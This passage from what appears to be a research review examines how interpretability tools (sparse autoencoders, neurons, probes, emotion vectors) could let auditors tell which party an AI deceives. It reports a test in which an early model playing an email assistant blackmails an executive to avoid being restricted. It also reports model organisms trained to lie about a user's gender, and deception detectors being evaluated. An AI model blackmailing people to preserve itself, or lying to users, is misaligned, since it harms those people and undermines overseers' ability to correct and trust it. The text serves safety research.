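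The dictionary or its labels may have dropped the relation. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that a failed search for a feature could be due to the choice of representation, the dictionary's constraints, its training data or the way the SAE computes feature strengths. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) used controlled tests to try to separate the effect of how strengths are computed from the quality of the dictionary. The main problem was that SAEs had learned the wrong directions, and a better method of computing strengths couldn't make up for this. With 5,000 underlying features, even a classical alternative to SAEs found directions with a similarity of only about 0.25 to the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. So an SAE may well miss an echo feature that the theory predicts. This is a serious practical problem, but better dictionaries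 and labels would reduce it.

Finally, attention may carry the relation. How much an attention head copies from position s to position t depends on a score, which is the inner product of a "query" vector from position t and a "key" vector from position s. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) rewrites both vectors in GPT-2 as sums of features. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair of a query feature and a key feature. For example, a query for "whoever the lender deceived" might match a key at "regulator". The feature lists for the two positions could contain both the query feature and the key feature without showing that they are related.

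In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a head that suppresses attention between related entities, such as a country and its own cities. Any description of this head has to mention both entities. With identifiers, too, the information is in the match between two tags. A feature is a direction in the vector at one position, so a larger dictionary or a better label can't make it describe two positions. Researchers could apply dictionary learning to the differences between tokens instead, but the result would no longer be a list of what is active at each token.

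A feature list may miss the relation for only part of a single run of the model. Once a head has copied "regulator" to a later position, the copied information is part of the vector there, and an SAE may show it as an echo feature. Even then, the head may be better evidence than the feature. In Munigety's experiment, copying one head's output from one prompt to another was enough to switch the model's preference between names, and it worked almost as well on reworded prompts. The name features still fired on the reworded prompts, but removing them had less than half the effect it had on the original ones.

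### Does it help to use neurons instead?

In late 2026 several researchers argued that auditors could often read individual neurons instead of using SAEs. A neuron here is a single unit in one of the model's MLP layers, which process each token position separately. Researchers had mostly given up on neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work from Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

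If these results hold up, they will improve the entries in the list but won't change its form. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. The combined output of a layer's neurons is therefore a weighted sum and, like the sum of SAE features, is unaffected by order.

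A neuron that responds to a combination of inputs could act as a pair feature for "assistant deceives user", but not if it receives a vector that already contains the sum of all four role-marked parties. Its input is then the same whether the assistant deceives the user or the regulator, so it will fire in both cases or in neither.

Neurons do have the practical advantage of being part of the model, so the auditor doesn't have to worry that a dictionary failed to learn them. Their labels are still a problem, though. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, that adds "John" when the model is naming either the Gospel writer or John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. The neuron's automated description doesn't mention John because it covers only the texts that activate the neuron, not what the neuron adds to the output, so an auditor should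 look at both.

Lists of neurons can also be long. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model, which increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. That left 320 neurons per layer for each token, more than the average number of active features in the SAE for a whole layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

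In this work, only the study of circuits goes beyond a list. Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output. In the loan example, this kind of trace might show whether a "concealment" neuron is responding to the lender's brochure or to the assistant's own plan. But the brochure and the plan are at different token positions, and MLP neurons can't move information between positions. So the trace would have to pass through attention heads, which Luger and colleagues consider harder to visualise than neurons, partly because a head is active across the whole text.

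## Where do language models store who did what to whom?

A model that correctly answers "Who deceived whom?" must have the answer somewhere in its activity by the time it writes. To find out where, researchers give models sentences that differ only in who plays which role, then compare, read or edit the resulting vectors. In 2025, psychologists found little sign of roles in the vectors that auditors commonly read, but a year later other researchers read roles from the same kind of vector almost perfectly. Much of the disagreement between these findings seems to come from the readouts, the methods used to extract information from a vector, rather than from what the models represent.

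### Sentences with the roles reversed

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, started with 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author", in which either person could plausibly have saved the other. They wrote four variations on each:

| Roles | Grammar | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Active, with near-synonyms | The attorney rescued the writer |
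| Same | Passive | The author was saved by the lawyer |
| Reversed | Active | The author saved the lawyer |
| Reversed | Passive, with near-synonyms | The attorney was rescued by the writer |

They tested BERT and GPT-2 small, which have just over 100 million parameters each, and Llama 2 and Persimmon, which have 7 and 8 billion. For each sentence they recorded one vector, at the final full stop or, in BERT, at a special token that summarises the text. They then measured the angle between pairs of vectors.

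In all four models, "The lawyer saved the author" was closer to "The author saved the lawyer" than to "The author was saved by the lawyer". Sentences with the same grammar but opposite meanings were closer than sentences with the same meaning but different grammar. People who rated such pairs judged the ones with the same meaning to be more similar.

This result shows that grammar affects the vectors more than roles do, but a passive verb could change most of a vector while a small part of it still marked the rescuer. Denning and colleagues looked for such a part in a second experiment. They wrote 50 sets of 24 sentences about giving, ranging from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man". Each set used 12 grammatical structures, each in two versions with the giver and recipient swapped.

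They trained a linear classifier to judge whether two sentences had the same roles, using the difference between the sentences' vectors. The classifier compares a weighted sum of that difference's entries with a threshold. They trained it on ten structures and tested it on the other two. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, and most layers of most models scored below 0.6. The best layer, in GPT-2, averaged somewhere between 0.59 and 0.67, but its accuracy ranged from 0.32 to 0.995 depending on which structures they held out.

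Attention gave a much clearer signal. Denning and colleagues trained classifiers on the attention weights between words for each of BERT's 144 heads, and the best head reached 0.79. In that head, in most structures, the verb put more weight on the giver than on the recipient, whichever came first. An auditor who recorded only the vectors would have missed the study's best evidence of roles.

The study is limited to models from 2023 or earlier, none of which had any training beyond word prediction. The main analysis used a single token per sentence, although averaging over all tokens gave similar results. The attention analysis needed weights in both directions, so it covered only BERT, which, unlike current chat models, reads text in both directions. Denning and colleagues also didn't test whether BERT uses that head when it predicts words.

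The classifier may also have missed information that was there because of how its task was set up. Suppose a model adds a vector r when the man is the giver and subtracts it when the woman is. The difference between two sentences then contains no r term if the giver is the same, and either 2r or −2r if the givers differ, depending on which sentence comes first. No single threshold separates both 2r and −2r from zero. Unless the order within each pair was fixed, the classifier could fail even if the giver was easy to read from each sentence alone. This can't be the whole explanation, since a similar classifier did well on attention weights.

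### What the full stop contains

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) used a stronger readout on the same token. They recorded the vector at the final full stop in seven models, including a larger GPT-2, and trained a small transformer to reproduce the preceding sentence from that vector alone. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", it made no mistakes in any model or layer they tested. The sentence could equally well have been "The poet helped the spy", so the vector must distinguish the two.

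With more complicated sentences, the vectors seemed to record mainly word order rather than grammatical position. This may help explain the earlier failure. The first person mentioned usually acts if the verb is active and is acted on if it is passive. A linear classifier that receives "the lawyer comes first" and "the verb is passive" as two separate signals can only add them up, and no weighted sum gives the right answer in all four cases. The vector may contain everything needed to work out the roles, but in a form that a linear classifier can't use.

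Newer models seem to go further and compute the roles themselves. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters on sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, varying the roles, word order and grammar independently. A linear probe on the sentence's last token identified the roles almost perfectly.

They also tested the J-lens, a readout that describes a vector as a short list of vocabulary words. Its output looks much like a feature list, although it isn't an SAE. They split each vector into the part that the 16 strongest words account for and the remainder, and trained a probe on each:

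| Probe trained on | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| The remainder | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| A random part of the same size as the word list | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| The word-list part | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

The list of words contained less information about roles than a random part of the vector of the same size. Nearly everything the probe needed was in the rest of the vector. SAE features might do better, since Zhang and McCoy found role-specific ones when they trained SAEs on a single sentence pattern. But an auditor who relied on the J-lens would wrongly conclude that these models don't represent roles.

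However, a part of the vector that is hard to read can still affect the model's answers. When Dawlah and colleagues removed the ten strongest word directions at one party's own token, Gemma-3-27B-IT's accuracy on questions about roles fell from 0.99 to 0.74, though it still answered questions about the parties' professions well. The other two models showed no damage specific to roles.

The probe got near-perfect scores only on pairs of people it had already seen in training. When Dawlah and colleagues trained it on two pairs and tested it on a third, accuracy at the last token fell below chance. They attribute this to the set-up of the test, but there would be little reason to expect success anyway if the model stores role-specific copies of each concept. A probe trained on doctors and nurses learns the direction that separates "the doctor acts on the nurse" from the reverse, and that direction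 would then have little to do with teachers and students. An auditor who trains a probe on assistants deceiving users shouldn't assume that it will work for lenders and regulators.

Probes that read a party's own token transferred somewhat to new pairs, but their accuracy was only 59% to 64%. Part of this error is unavoidable. "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer" begin with the same two words, so a left-to-right model computes the same vector at "doctor" in both. If the doctor comes first in half of such sentences, no probe at that token can score above 75%.

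A behavioural check helps show whether the model or the readout is at fault. Dawlah and colleagues asked "Who treated someone?" after each sentence and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers. After "The doctor treated the lawyer", one model gave "doctor" a probability of over 99%. After "The doctor was treated by the lawyer", it gave "lawyer" 73% and "doctor" 27%. If a model answers correctly for both versions of a role-reversed pair, it can work out the relation, and a readout that shows no difference between them is missing information the model has. If it gets one wrong, the relation may be absent from the model.

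### Identifiers and coordinates

Other experiments study how models keep several relations apart, as in "Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie". Models may do this with the shared tags described earlier. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) traces the evidence for such tags to Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt, who called them binding IDs in 2023. Later work found that the IDs reflect the order in which things appear, so Ann is marked as the second person and pie as the second food.

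The main evidence comes from a technique called patching. Researchers run a model on two texts, copy a vector from one run into the other, and see how the answer changes. They choose the texts so that each theory of what the vector contains predicts a different answer.

Dai and colleagues used patching and similar edits to study passages with several people and several relations. In a typical passage, Sean hails from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. They gave each place two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation. Berlin is (2, 2), because Jose is the second person and living somewhere is the second relation. In the middle layers of two 8-billion-parameter models, the vector at each place name contained both numbers, and plotting the vectors produced a rough grid. Dai and colleagues call each position in the grid a cell.

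To test whether the models use the grid, they moved the vector for a place such as "Berlin" around it and asked "Sean to Perm, Jose to?" The model favoured Berlin most when Berlin's vector was in the correct cell. They also changed which relation the question asked about. In "Sean to Phoenix, Jose to?", raising the relation number of "Phoenix" from 1 to 2 should change the answer from Austin to Berlin, and such edits had the predicted effect in all five subject areas tested. Disturbing the vectors along the grid's directions reduced accuracy, whereas disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect.

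The grid kept its shape when Dai and colleagues removed some facts or changed their order, and relations with similar meanings had similar coordinates, so the numbers aren't just a count of words. But the grid's location in the model's activity depended on the subject of the passage. A readout trained on passages about cities often worked poorly on another subject until the researchers corrected for the average difference between the two subjects.

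Coordinates are useful to an auditor only with a key. An auditor can't use "person 2, relation 2" to detect deception without knowing who the second person is and what the second relation is. With a key, the method can work well. For short texts about a nurse and a CEO, Dai and colleagues could tell with about 95% accuracy which character the word "female" described, whether or not the text matched the stereotype. This was better than the published results for propositional probes. But on real documents, they could find the signal only when a passage resembled the training examples.

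Pooling separates parties from their tags, just as it loses the pairing of role features. Suppose a model adds the tag t₁ to the victim of one deception and t₂ to the victim of another. If the two victims swap places, the sum of their vectors stays the same:

(user + t₁) + (regulator + t₂) = (regulator + t₁) + (user + t₂)

Later tokens may still contain a combined record of who was deceived by whom, so an auditor should look for roles before pooling.

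These experiments show how a model connects the members of a pair, but not how it marks which one acted. When the pair is Ann and a pie, it is obvious which one loves the other. In a deception, both parties are usually people or organisations, and an auditor needs to know both which two belong together and which of them is the deceiver.

### How models look up a party

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that models don't rely on order alone. They point out that the strongest earlier evidence for order came from texts with only two or three pairs. They used patching to test nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on longer lists.

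In their example, the first text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. They copied the vector at the last token of the second text into the first. The new answer shows what the vector contained:

| Content of the copied vector | Answer in the first text |
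|---|---|
| The position of the pair: "the second one" | Jam |
| The person in the question: "whatever goes with Ann" | Ale |
| A pointer to the answer: "the word *pie*" | Pie |

All three answers occurred. With 20 groups of items in the text, position largely determined the answer when the copied position was near the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring groups. The models compensated with the other two methods. A formula combining all three methods predicted one small model's answers very closely, scoring 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for position alone.

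The pointer is hard to distinguish from the answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran another test in which the second text's answer was "cod", a word that didn't appear in the first text. If the vector had already contained the answer, the model should have output "cod". It didn't, because the pointer had nothing to point to. When they copied the vector from one layer later, the model output "cod".

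An auditor who reads the last token may therefore find a position, a name, a pointer or the final answer, depending on the layer. At earlier layers, a feature list might not show "regulator", even though the model is about to look up the regulator.

Long conversations create a different problem. Gur-Arieh and colleagues put up to 10,000 tokens of irrelevant text between the items in a test of a 2-billion-parameter model. Position became nearly useless for finding items in the first half of the list, except the first one, and looking things up by name also became weaker. In a long transcript with many parties, the model itself may lose track of who did what to whom. A better readout can't recover a relation that the model has confused, but it might reveal the confusion.

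### Who knows about the fee?

To deceive someone deliberately, a model has to keep track of what that person knows. In the loan example, an assistant that hides a fee from the user relies on the user not having seen it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied how models track what characters believe in short stories. Bob fills one container with a drink, Carla fills another, and the model must then say what one of them believes is in a container. If neither can see what the other is doing, Bob cannot know what Carla poured.

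Prakash and colleagues found a process with two lookups in Llama-3-70B-Instruct:

1. The model numbers the characters, containers and drinks in order of appearance. It copies the numbers of the character and the container to the token for the matching drink.
2. When the question names a character and a container, the model copies their numbers to the last token.
3. Attention finds the drink with the same two numbers and retrieves that drink's own number.
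4. Attention uses this number to retrieve the drink's name.

The researchers confirmed the final steps by patching. In one case, the correct answer was coffee in the original story and tea in the other. When they copied the last token's vector from the other story into the original at layers between 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. The theory predicts this, because at those layers the vector contained only the number of the first drink, and the first drink in the original story was beer. After layer 56, the same edit produced "tea", so by then the vector contained the answer.

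When the story says that Bob can see Carla, the model creates another identifier that connects the observer with the person observed. It uses this identifier to retrieve information about Carla's actions and add it to what Bob knows. Prakash and colleagues report similar mechanisms in two other models, the larger with 405 billion parameters.

In this account, attention tracks who knows what by matching numbers at different tokens, so the model doesn't need a feature such as "Bob doesn't know". This fits the finding by Steele and colleagues that a model can store a colour the same way whether the colour is real or something a character believes. An auditor looking for a deceived user would have to find out which facts the model connects with the user, and a list of the concepts active at the user's token probably won't show that.

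Testing a model on these stories is still very different from auditing it. Prakash and colleagues analysed 80 examples at a time, all of which the model had answered correctly, and the prompt explained the rules, including when to answer "unknown". A model that can track Bob's ignorance could use that ability to deceive him, warn him or answer a question about him.

### Do models keep a running record?

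An auditor might hope to find, somewhere in the model, an up-to-date summary of the situation that includes each party's role and knowledge. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in a simpler setting. Their texts describe the contents of seven boxes and then a series of changes, such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2". The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to complete the sentence.

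At this last token, linear probes could detect with almost 90% accuracy whether an object was in the box in question. Probes for the location of every object in every box scored below 30% on the objects that the text mentioned. Other probes could easily identify which objects the text had mentioned, but CodeLlama-13B, the main model in the study, didn't seem to organise them by box. It collected the relevant facts only once the text specified which box to describe. Tests on Llama-3.1-70B supported this conclusion.

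This is compatible with the full-stop results, because remembering a sentence's wording is different from working out its consequences. But it means that any single token is unlikely to contain a complete account of who did what to whom. While an assistant is writing the interest rate in a loan comparison, for example, its current vector may contain little about who is hiding what from whom, because the next word doesn't depend on that information.

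The auditor could add a question to the end of the transcript, such as "Who doesn't know about the fee?", and read the model's activity there. The question prompts the model to collect the relevant facts, but it may also make the model work out something that played no part in its original behaviour. A correct answer would show that the model can identify the person who was deceived, but not that it was taking advantage of that person's ignorance when it wrote the comparison. To show that it was, the auditor would have to edit the model's activity in the original conversation and see whether the advice changed.

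Tang and colleagues also found that models handle removal crudely. The instruction "Remove the jar from Box 2" puts a sort of "removed" tag on the jar, which makes the model less likely to mention it for any box. So if the hat is in Box 3 and the text says "Remove the hat from Box 0", the model may leave the hat out of Box 3, even though nothing should change. CodeLlama-13B made this mistake in 84% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. Erasing the tag restored the hat in roughly 60 to 65% of the failures.

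This could matter in an audit if something similar happens with beliefs. Suppose an assistant misleads both the user and the lender about a fee, then corrects only the lender. A model that marks the false belief as "removed" without recording whose belief it was might no longer represent the user as mistaken. This is a guess, because Tang and colleagues tested only objects in boxes, but an auditor could check it with a few role-reversed conversations.

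### From toy prompts to current models

Some of these findings probably apply well beyond the prompts that produced them. Models from different developers, ranging from 2 to 405 billion parameters, all seem to use order to connect things and attention to look them up. McCoy and colleagues also showed that GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, relies on roles in ordinary language tasks. When they edited its activity for "The economists stopped the polite tourists" so that "polite" described the economists, the model behaved as if the sentence had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Such edits succeeded 98% of the time.

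This success required changes at many tokens. When McCoy and colleagues edited only the word's own token, replacing one word with another still worked almost as well, but changing a word's role worked much less often. They conclude that GPT-OSS stores a word's identity mostly at its own token and spreads its role over several. So if an auditor steers a model at one token and sees no change in who does what, that is only weak evidence that the model ignores roles.

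Models that process images may spread this information even more widely. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read an object's position from the parts of an image that showed the object. The same probes found position information in the empty background. An auditor who checks only the tokens for the relevant objects would miss some of the position information.

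The details are much less likely to carry over. Layer and head numbers differ between models, and error rates can change quickly with size. When a text described an object being removed and later put in another box, CodeLlama-13B wrongly left it out in 62% of cases, but Llama-3.1-70B did so in only 1%. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reports that the function of individual neurons can also change. Switching off the neurons associated with the agent of a sentence made performance worse in its smallest models but better in its largest, which had only 57 million parameters. An auditor should therefore repeat the key tests on the model under audit, using role-reversed pairs that resemble the real conversations.

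Another gap is that these experiments, like those by Steele and colleagues, concern characters in a text, whereas an assistant's own part in a deception may never appear in the text. This gap is harder to close with more test sentences. A model could represent its own role in the same way as Bob's, but none of these experiments tested that.

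## Can internal signals show whose emotion or whose lie is represented?

Emotions are useful for testing how a model represents itself and other people. A user can be furious while the assistant stays calm, so researchers can vary the two emotions separately and see what changes inside the model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*.

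The researchers first had the model write short stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They ran the stories through the model and averaged its activity over all the stories for each emotion. They then subtracted the average across emotions, which left one direction for each, such as "desperate" or "calm", that they call an emotion vector. Each vector is a feature in the usual sense, although they found it by averaging rather than with an SAE. Because the stories had many characters, averaging probably also removed most of what was specific to any one person.

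Sofroniew and colleagues take no position on whether the model feels anything. An auditor has the more modest task of finding out whose emotion a vector represents when several people are involved.

### Present speaker and other speaker

In eight test prompts, the user's mood should differ from that of the Assistant, the character the model plays in a chat. One user, for example, complains that the last response was a waste of time. The researchers read the vectors at the end of the user's message and at the last token before the reply. The two sets of readings were almost uncorrelated (0.11). The readings just before the reply predicted the emotions in the reply better (correlation 0.87) than those at the end of the user's message did (0.59). So the same vectors mostly represent the user's emotion during the user's turn and the Assistant's during its own.

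A signal's position in the text doesn't always show whose emotion it represents. In another prompt, the user feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active while the model was still reading the user's message, even though the user wasn't terrified. Sofroniew and colleagues attribute the signal to the model's assessment of the situation, so an auditor would be wrong to assign it to the user because it appeared in the user's message.

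To separate the parties more carefully, they generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and gave each a random emotion. An excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant. For each emotion they then computed four vectors, one for each combination of whose emotion it was and whose turn the model was reading:

| | On the human's turns | On the Assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| **Human's emotion** | Present speaker | Other speaker |
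| **Assistant's emotion** | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The vector for the Assistant's anger on the Assistant's turns was very similar to the vector for the human's anger on the human's turns. The vectors for the other speaker's anger (the human's on the Assistant's turns and the Assistant's on the human's turns) also resembled each other, but they were nearly at right angles to the first two. If the model had one direction for the human's anger and another for the Assistant's, the vector for each one's anger would have been similar on both speakers' turns.

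The words "I" and "you" work the same way, since they refer to different people depending on who is talking. The pattern also held when the two speakers had generic character names, so it doesn't depend on one of them being an AI assistant. The researchers can't rule out an Assistant-specific representation that their method missed.

In a two-person chat, an auditor can work out whose anger it is because the chat format shows who is speaking. On the Assistant's turn, "present speaker angry" refers to the Assistant and "other speaker angry" to the user. Labeling the first signal "the Assistant's anger" would be wrong on the user's turns, when it refers to the user. With three parties, "other speaker" could refer to either of two people, a case the experiment did not cover because it had only two speakers.

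The "other speaker" vectors also seem to include a reaction to the other person. When the researchers added the "other speaker angry" vector while the Assistant was answering a neutral greeting, the Assistant apologised. That vector has a cosine similarity of 0.34 with "present speaker guilty", so when it alone is active at strength 1, the guilt vector will read about 0.34. A faint guilt signal on the Assistant's turn may therefore mean only that the user is angry. The exact overlaps are somewhat uncertain because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the dialogues itself and may have paired some emotions more convincingly than others.

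### Does a character's emotion persist?

The model can connect emotions with particular people in a text. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 scenarios in which two people feel different emotions and a later sentence mentions both people. When the text referred again to the first person mentioned, even with just a word like "her", the vector for that person's emotion was low in early layers and rose in later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. This resembles the lookups that Prakash and colleagues found for beliefs, in which the model retrieves a fact about a character when that fact becomes relevant.

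An auditor might prefer a signal that stays on for as long as the Assistant is angry, whatever it is writing about. The researchers searched for one with a new set of dialogues. Each began with a description of how a character felt, but the character might then express the emotion, hide it, or talk about something else. They trained a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions the character had, where guessing would be right 6.7% of the time:

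| What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71% |
| Hides it | 76% |
| Discusses a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story | 76% |
| Discusses other people | 83% |

These encouraging numbers may not hold for other text, because the test dialogues came from the same generated collection as the training dialogues. When the researchers ran the classifier's directions over ordinary documents, the activations were very weak, and even the passages with the strongest activations had little emotional content. They concluded that the classifier had probably learned quirks of the generated text. Accuracy was by far the lowest on the neutral-topic dialogues, which are arguably the best test of a lasting state because the character's words reveal little of the emotion.

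A lasting emotional state might still exist in a form that a linear method can't find. It might also be implicit in the vectors that attention uses to look up information from earlier tokens, which would let the model retrieve the emotion when it became relevant. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a low "desperate" reading at one token that the character is no longer desperate.

The search did produce a different kind of signal, which the researchers call emotion deflection. Their "anger deflection" vector is active when someone has reason to be angry but doesn't show it, for example when a person says "I am not angry". It was also active when users insulted the Assistant and it replied calmly. But the vector responds to other speakers too, and when the researchers steered with vectors of this kind, characters tended to deny the emotion, so its activity doesn't establish that the Assistant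 is hiding anger. The vector also responded to some very positive prompts, which the researchers couldn't explain.

### Whose desperation leads to blackmail?

The study includes a safety test for blackmail in which the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that Kyle, the chief technology officer, is about to restrict Alex's capabilities and is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version was so aware of being tested that it didn't blackmail anyone.

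The table follows the "desperate" vector through one transcript. The last column is a reader's interpretation of the text, because the vector doesn't identify anyone.

| Passage | "Desperate" vector | Whose desperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Company news and praise for Alex | Low | Nobody's |
| Kyle begs a colleague to keep the affair private | Sharp rise | Kyle's |
| An email announces the restrictions on Alex | Rises further | Possibly Alex's |
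| Alex reasons that it has seven minutes left and decides to blackmail Kyle | High | Alex's |
| Alex answers an email praising its work | Falls | Nobody's |

An auditor who took the maximum over the whole transcript would learn that someone was desperate, but that would also be true if Alex had read Kyle's plea and done nothing. Sofroniew and colleagues used only the Assistant's turns when they ranked transcripts from more than 6,000 test scenarios. This excludes Kyle's email but not what Alex writes about Kyle. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a similar case in which the vectors temporarily follow a character's emotions while Claude writes a story and may return to Claude's own at the end.

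These cases seem to be common. The researchers also measured some of the vectors on transcripts from the model's training and looked at the transcripts where the vectors were most active. In most of them, the task called for an emotional tone, as in roleplay, or the model was reading about someone else's situation. Only some seemed to show the Assistant's own response, such as one where a "panicked" vector was active when the Assistant needed a user account that didn't exist.

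In one version of the scenario, the model blackmailed Kyle in 22% of runs. Steering the model by adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and subtracting the same amount reduced it to zero. When the vector was added, Alex reasoned frantically about its own destruction. But when the researchers added the same vector while the model completed the sentence "He feels", the model described a desperate man. The vector produced desperation in both cases, but who was desperate depended on the text.

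Prompts with higher "desperate" readings also tended to produce more blackmail across six versions of the scenario. Readings over the prompt cover Kyle's emails, so part of this correlation could come from how desperate Kyle sounds. The same trend appeared at the last token before the reply, which is better evidence about Alex.

### What a lie detector must tell apart

Deception detectors face the same problem, because at least five situations involve similar concepts:

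| Situation | Loan example | Is the assistant lying? |
|---|---|---|
| It lies | It has read about a fee but tells the user there is none | Yes |
| It reads about a lie | The user pastes in a news story about hidden fees | No |
| It plays a liar | The user asks it to act as a crooked broker | Not in the usual sense |
| Someone lies to it | The user overstates their income | No |
| It warns of a lie | It tells the user that the brochure's "no fees" is false | No |

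Smith and colleagues point out that a model could have a feature that separates true statements from false ones regardless of who produced them. This feature would be useful for detecting lies, but it might also respond to the false claims in the brochure. Suppose a test compares 500 lies with 500 ordinary honest answers. A detector that responds to any false statement in the text could get a perfect score and still flag every honest warning that quotes a false claim. How much a test can show about roles therefore depends mainly on which honest examples it includes.

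### Prompted lies and played liars

In 2025 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, prompted a model to be honest or dishonest and trained linear probes to tell the two apart. It reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and later studies have used them as a baseline. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute. They found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the alarm threshold, and correcting it reduced the share caught to 73.2%.

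That is still a strong result for a linear probe. But when prompts ask for dishonesty, the probe could be detecting the request rather than the dishonesty. Such prompts also make it unclear whether the model is lying or playing the part of a liar.

Smith and colleagues discuss an example from MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict what they believe or have been told. The model plays a secret agent who knows about a security breach and has to brief the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described its upright posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. The answer would count as dishonest under MASK. But the President is a character, and whoever wrote the prompt already knew about the breach, so the model may not have been trying to deceive anyone real.

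A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another developer, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think the prompt really changed its belief, in which case "I am Qwen" was false but sincere. With the MASK prompts, by contrast, telling the model it could stop roleplaying almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. Auditors could use the same follow-up to help tell whether a model is playing a role or stating a belief.

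Liars' Bench, another 2025 benchmark, includes both prompted lies and lies that models learned in training. It defines a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, and establishes the belief by asking the model several times without pressure. Apollo-style probes scored close to chance in many of its settings, as did a method that uses the model's answers to unrelated questions.

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, objects that this definition leaves out the intention to mislead. In one benchmark example, a model writes that Ankara is in Turkey, then that it will give a deceptive answer as an exercise, and then that Ankara is in Luxembourg. The benchmark counts this as deceptive, although the reader already knows the truth. A detector that scores well on such examples treats announced falsehoods as lies instead of distinguishing between them.

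### The same denial from two models

Cooney and colleagues tried to find cases where a model was clearly lying. They trained 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it. One of them believed the user was a woman. It used feminine endings when it translated the user's sentences into French, but when asked directly, it said it didn't know the user's gender, even though its written reasoning showed that it did.

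The honest examples in this test are well chosen because they come from the same model, answering questions on which it has nothing to hide, such as the user's age or hair colour. A detector that responds to any denial will fail, because "I don't know your gender" is a lie but "I don't know your age" is true.

Most detectors failed on the model organisms. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly accepted, so guessing scores 0.5. On prompted lies, the detectors that don't read the model's reasoning had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On the model organisms, Apollo's probe fell to 0.52 and the unrelated-questions method to 0.50. A new probe, trained on conversations that included the question "Did you lie?", reached 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers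 had selected for lies that were visible in that reasoning.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results in October. The team, which includes researchers at the safety organisation FAR.AI, collected 163,016 transcripts and labelled each by whether the assistant's final response contained something the model should know to be false. In most of the transcripts, someone asks the assistant about an earlier answer, for example "Did you answer accurately?" This produces four cases:

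| First answer | Reply to the follow-up | Is the reply false? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | "Yes" | No |
| Honest | "No" | Yes |
| Deceptive | "Yes" | Yes |
| Deceptive | "No" | No |

If the four cases are equally common, a probe that detects only an earlier deception or only the word "No" will be right half the time. To do better, the probe has to combine the answer with the reply. It must also classify a truthful confession as honest even though the conversation contains a lie. The confession is a useful control for talk about deception, although the assistant makes both statements.

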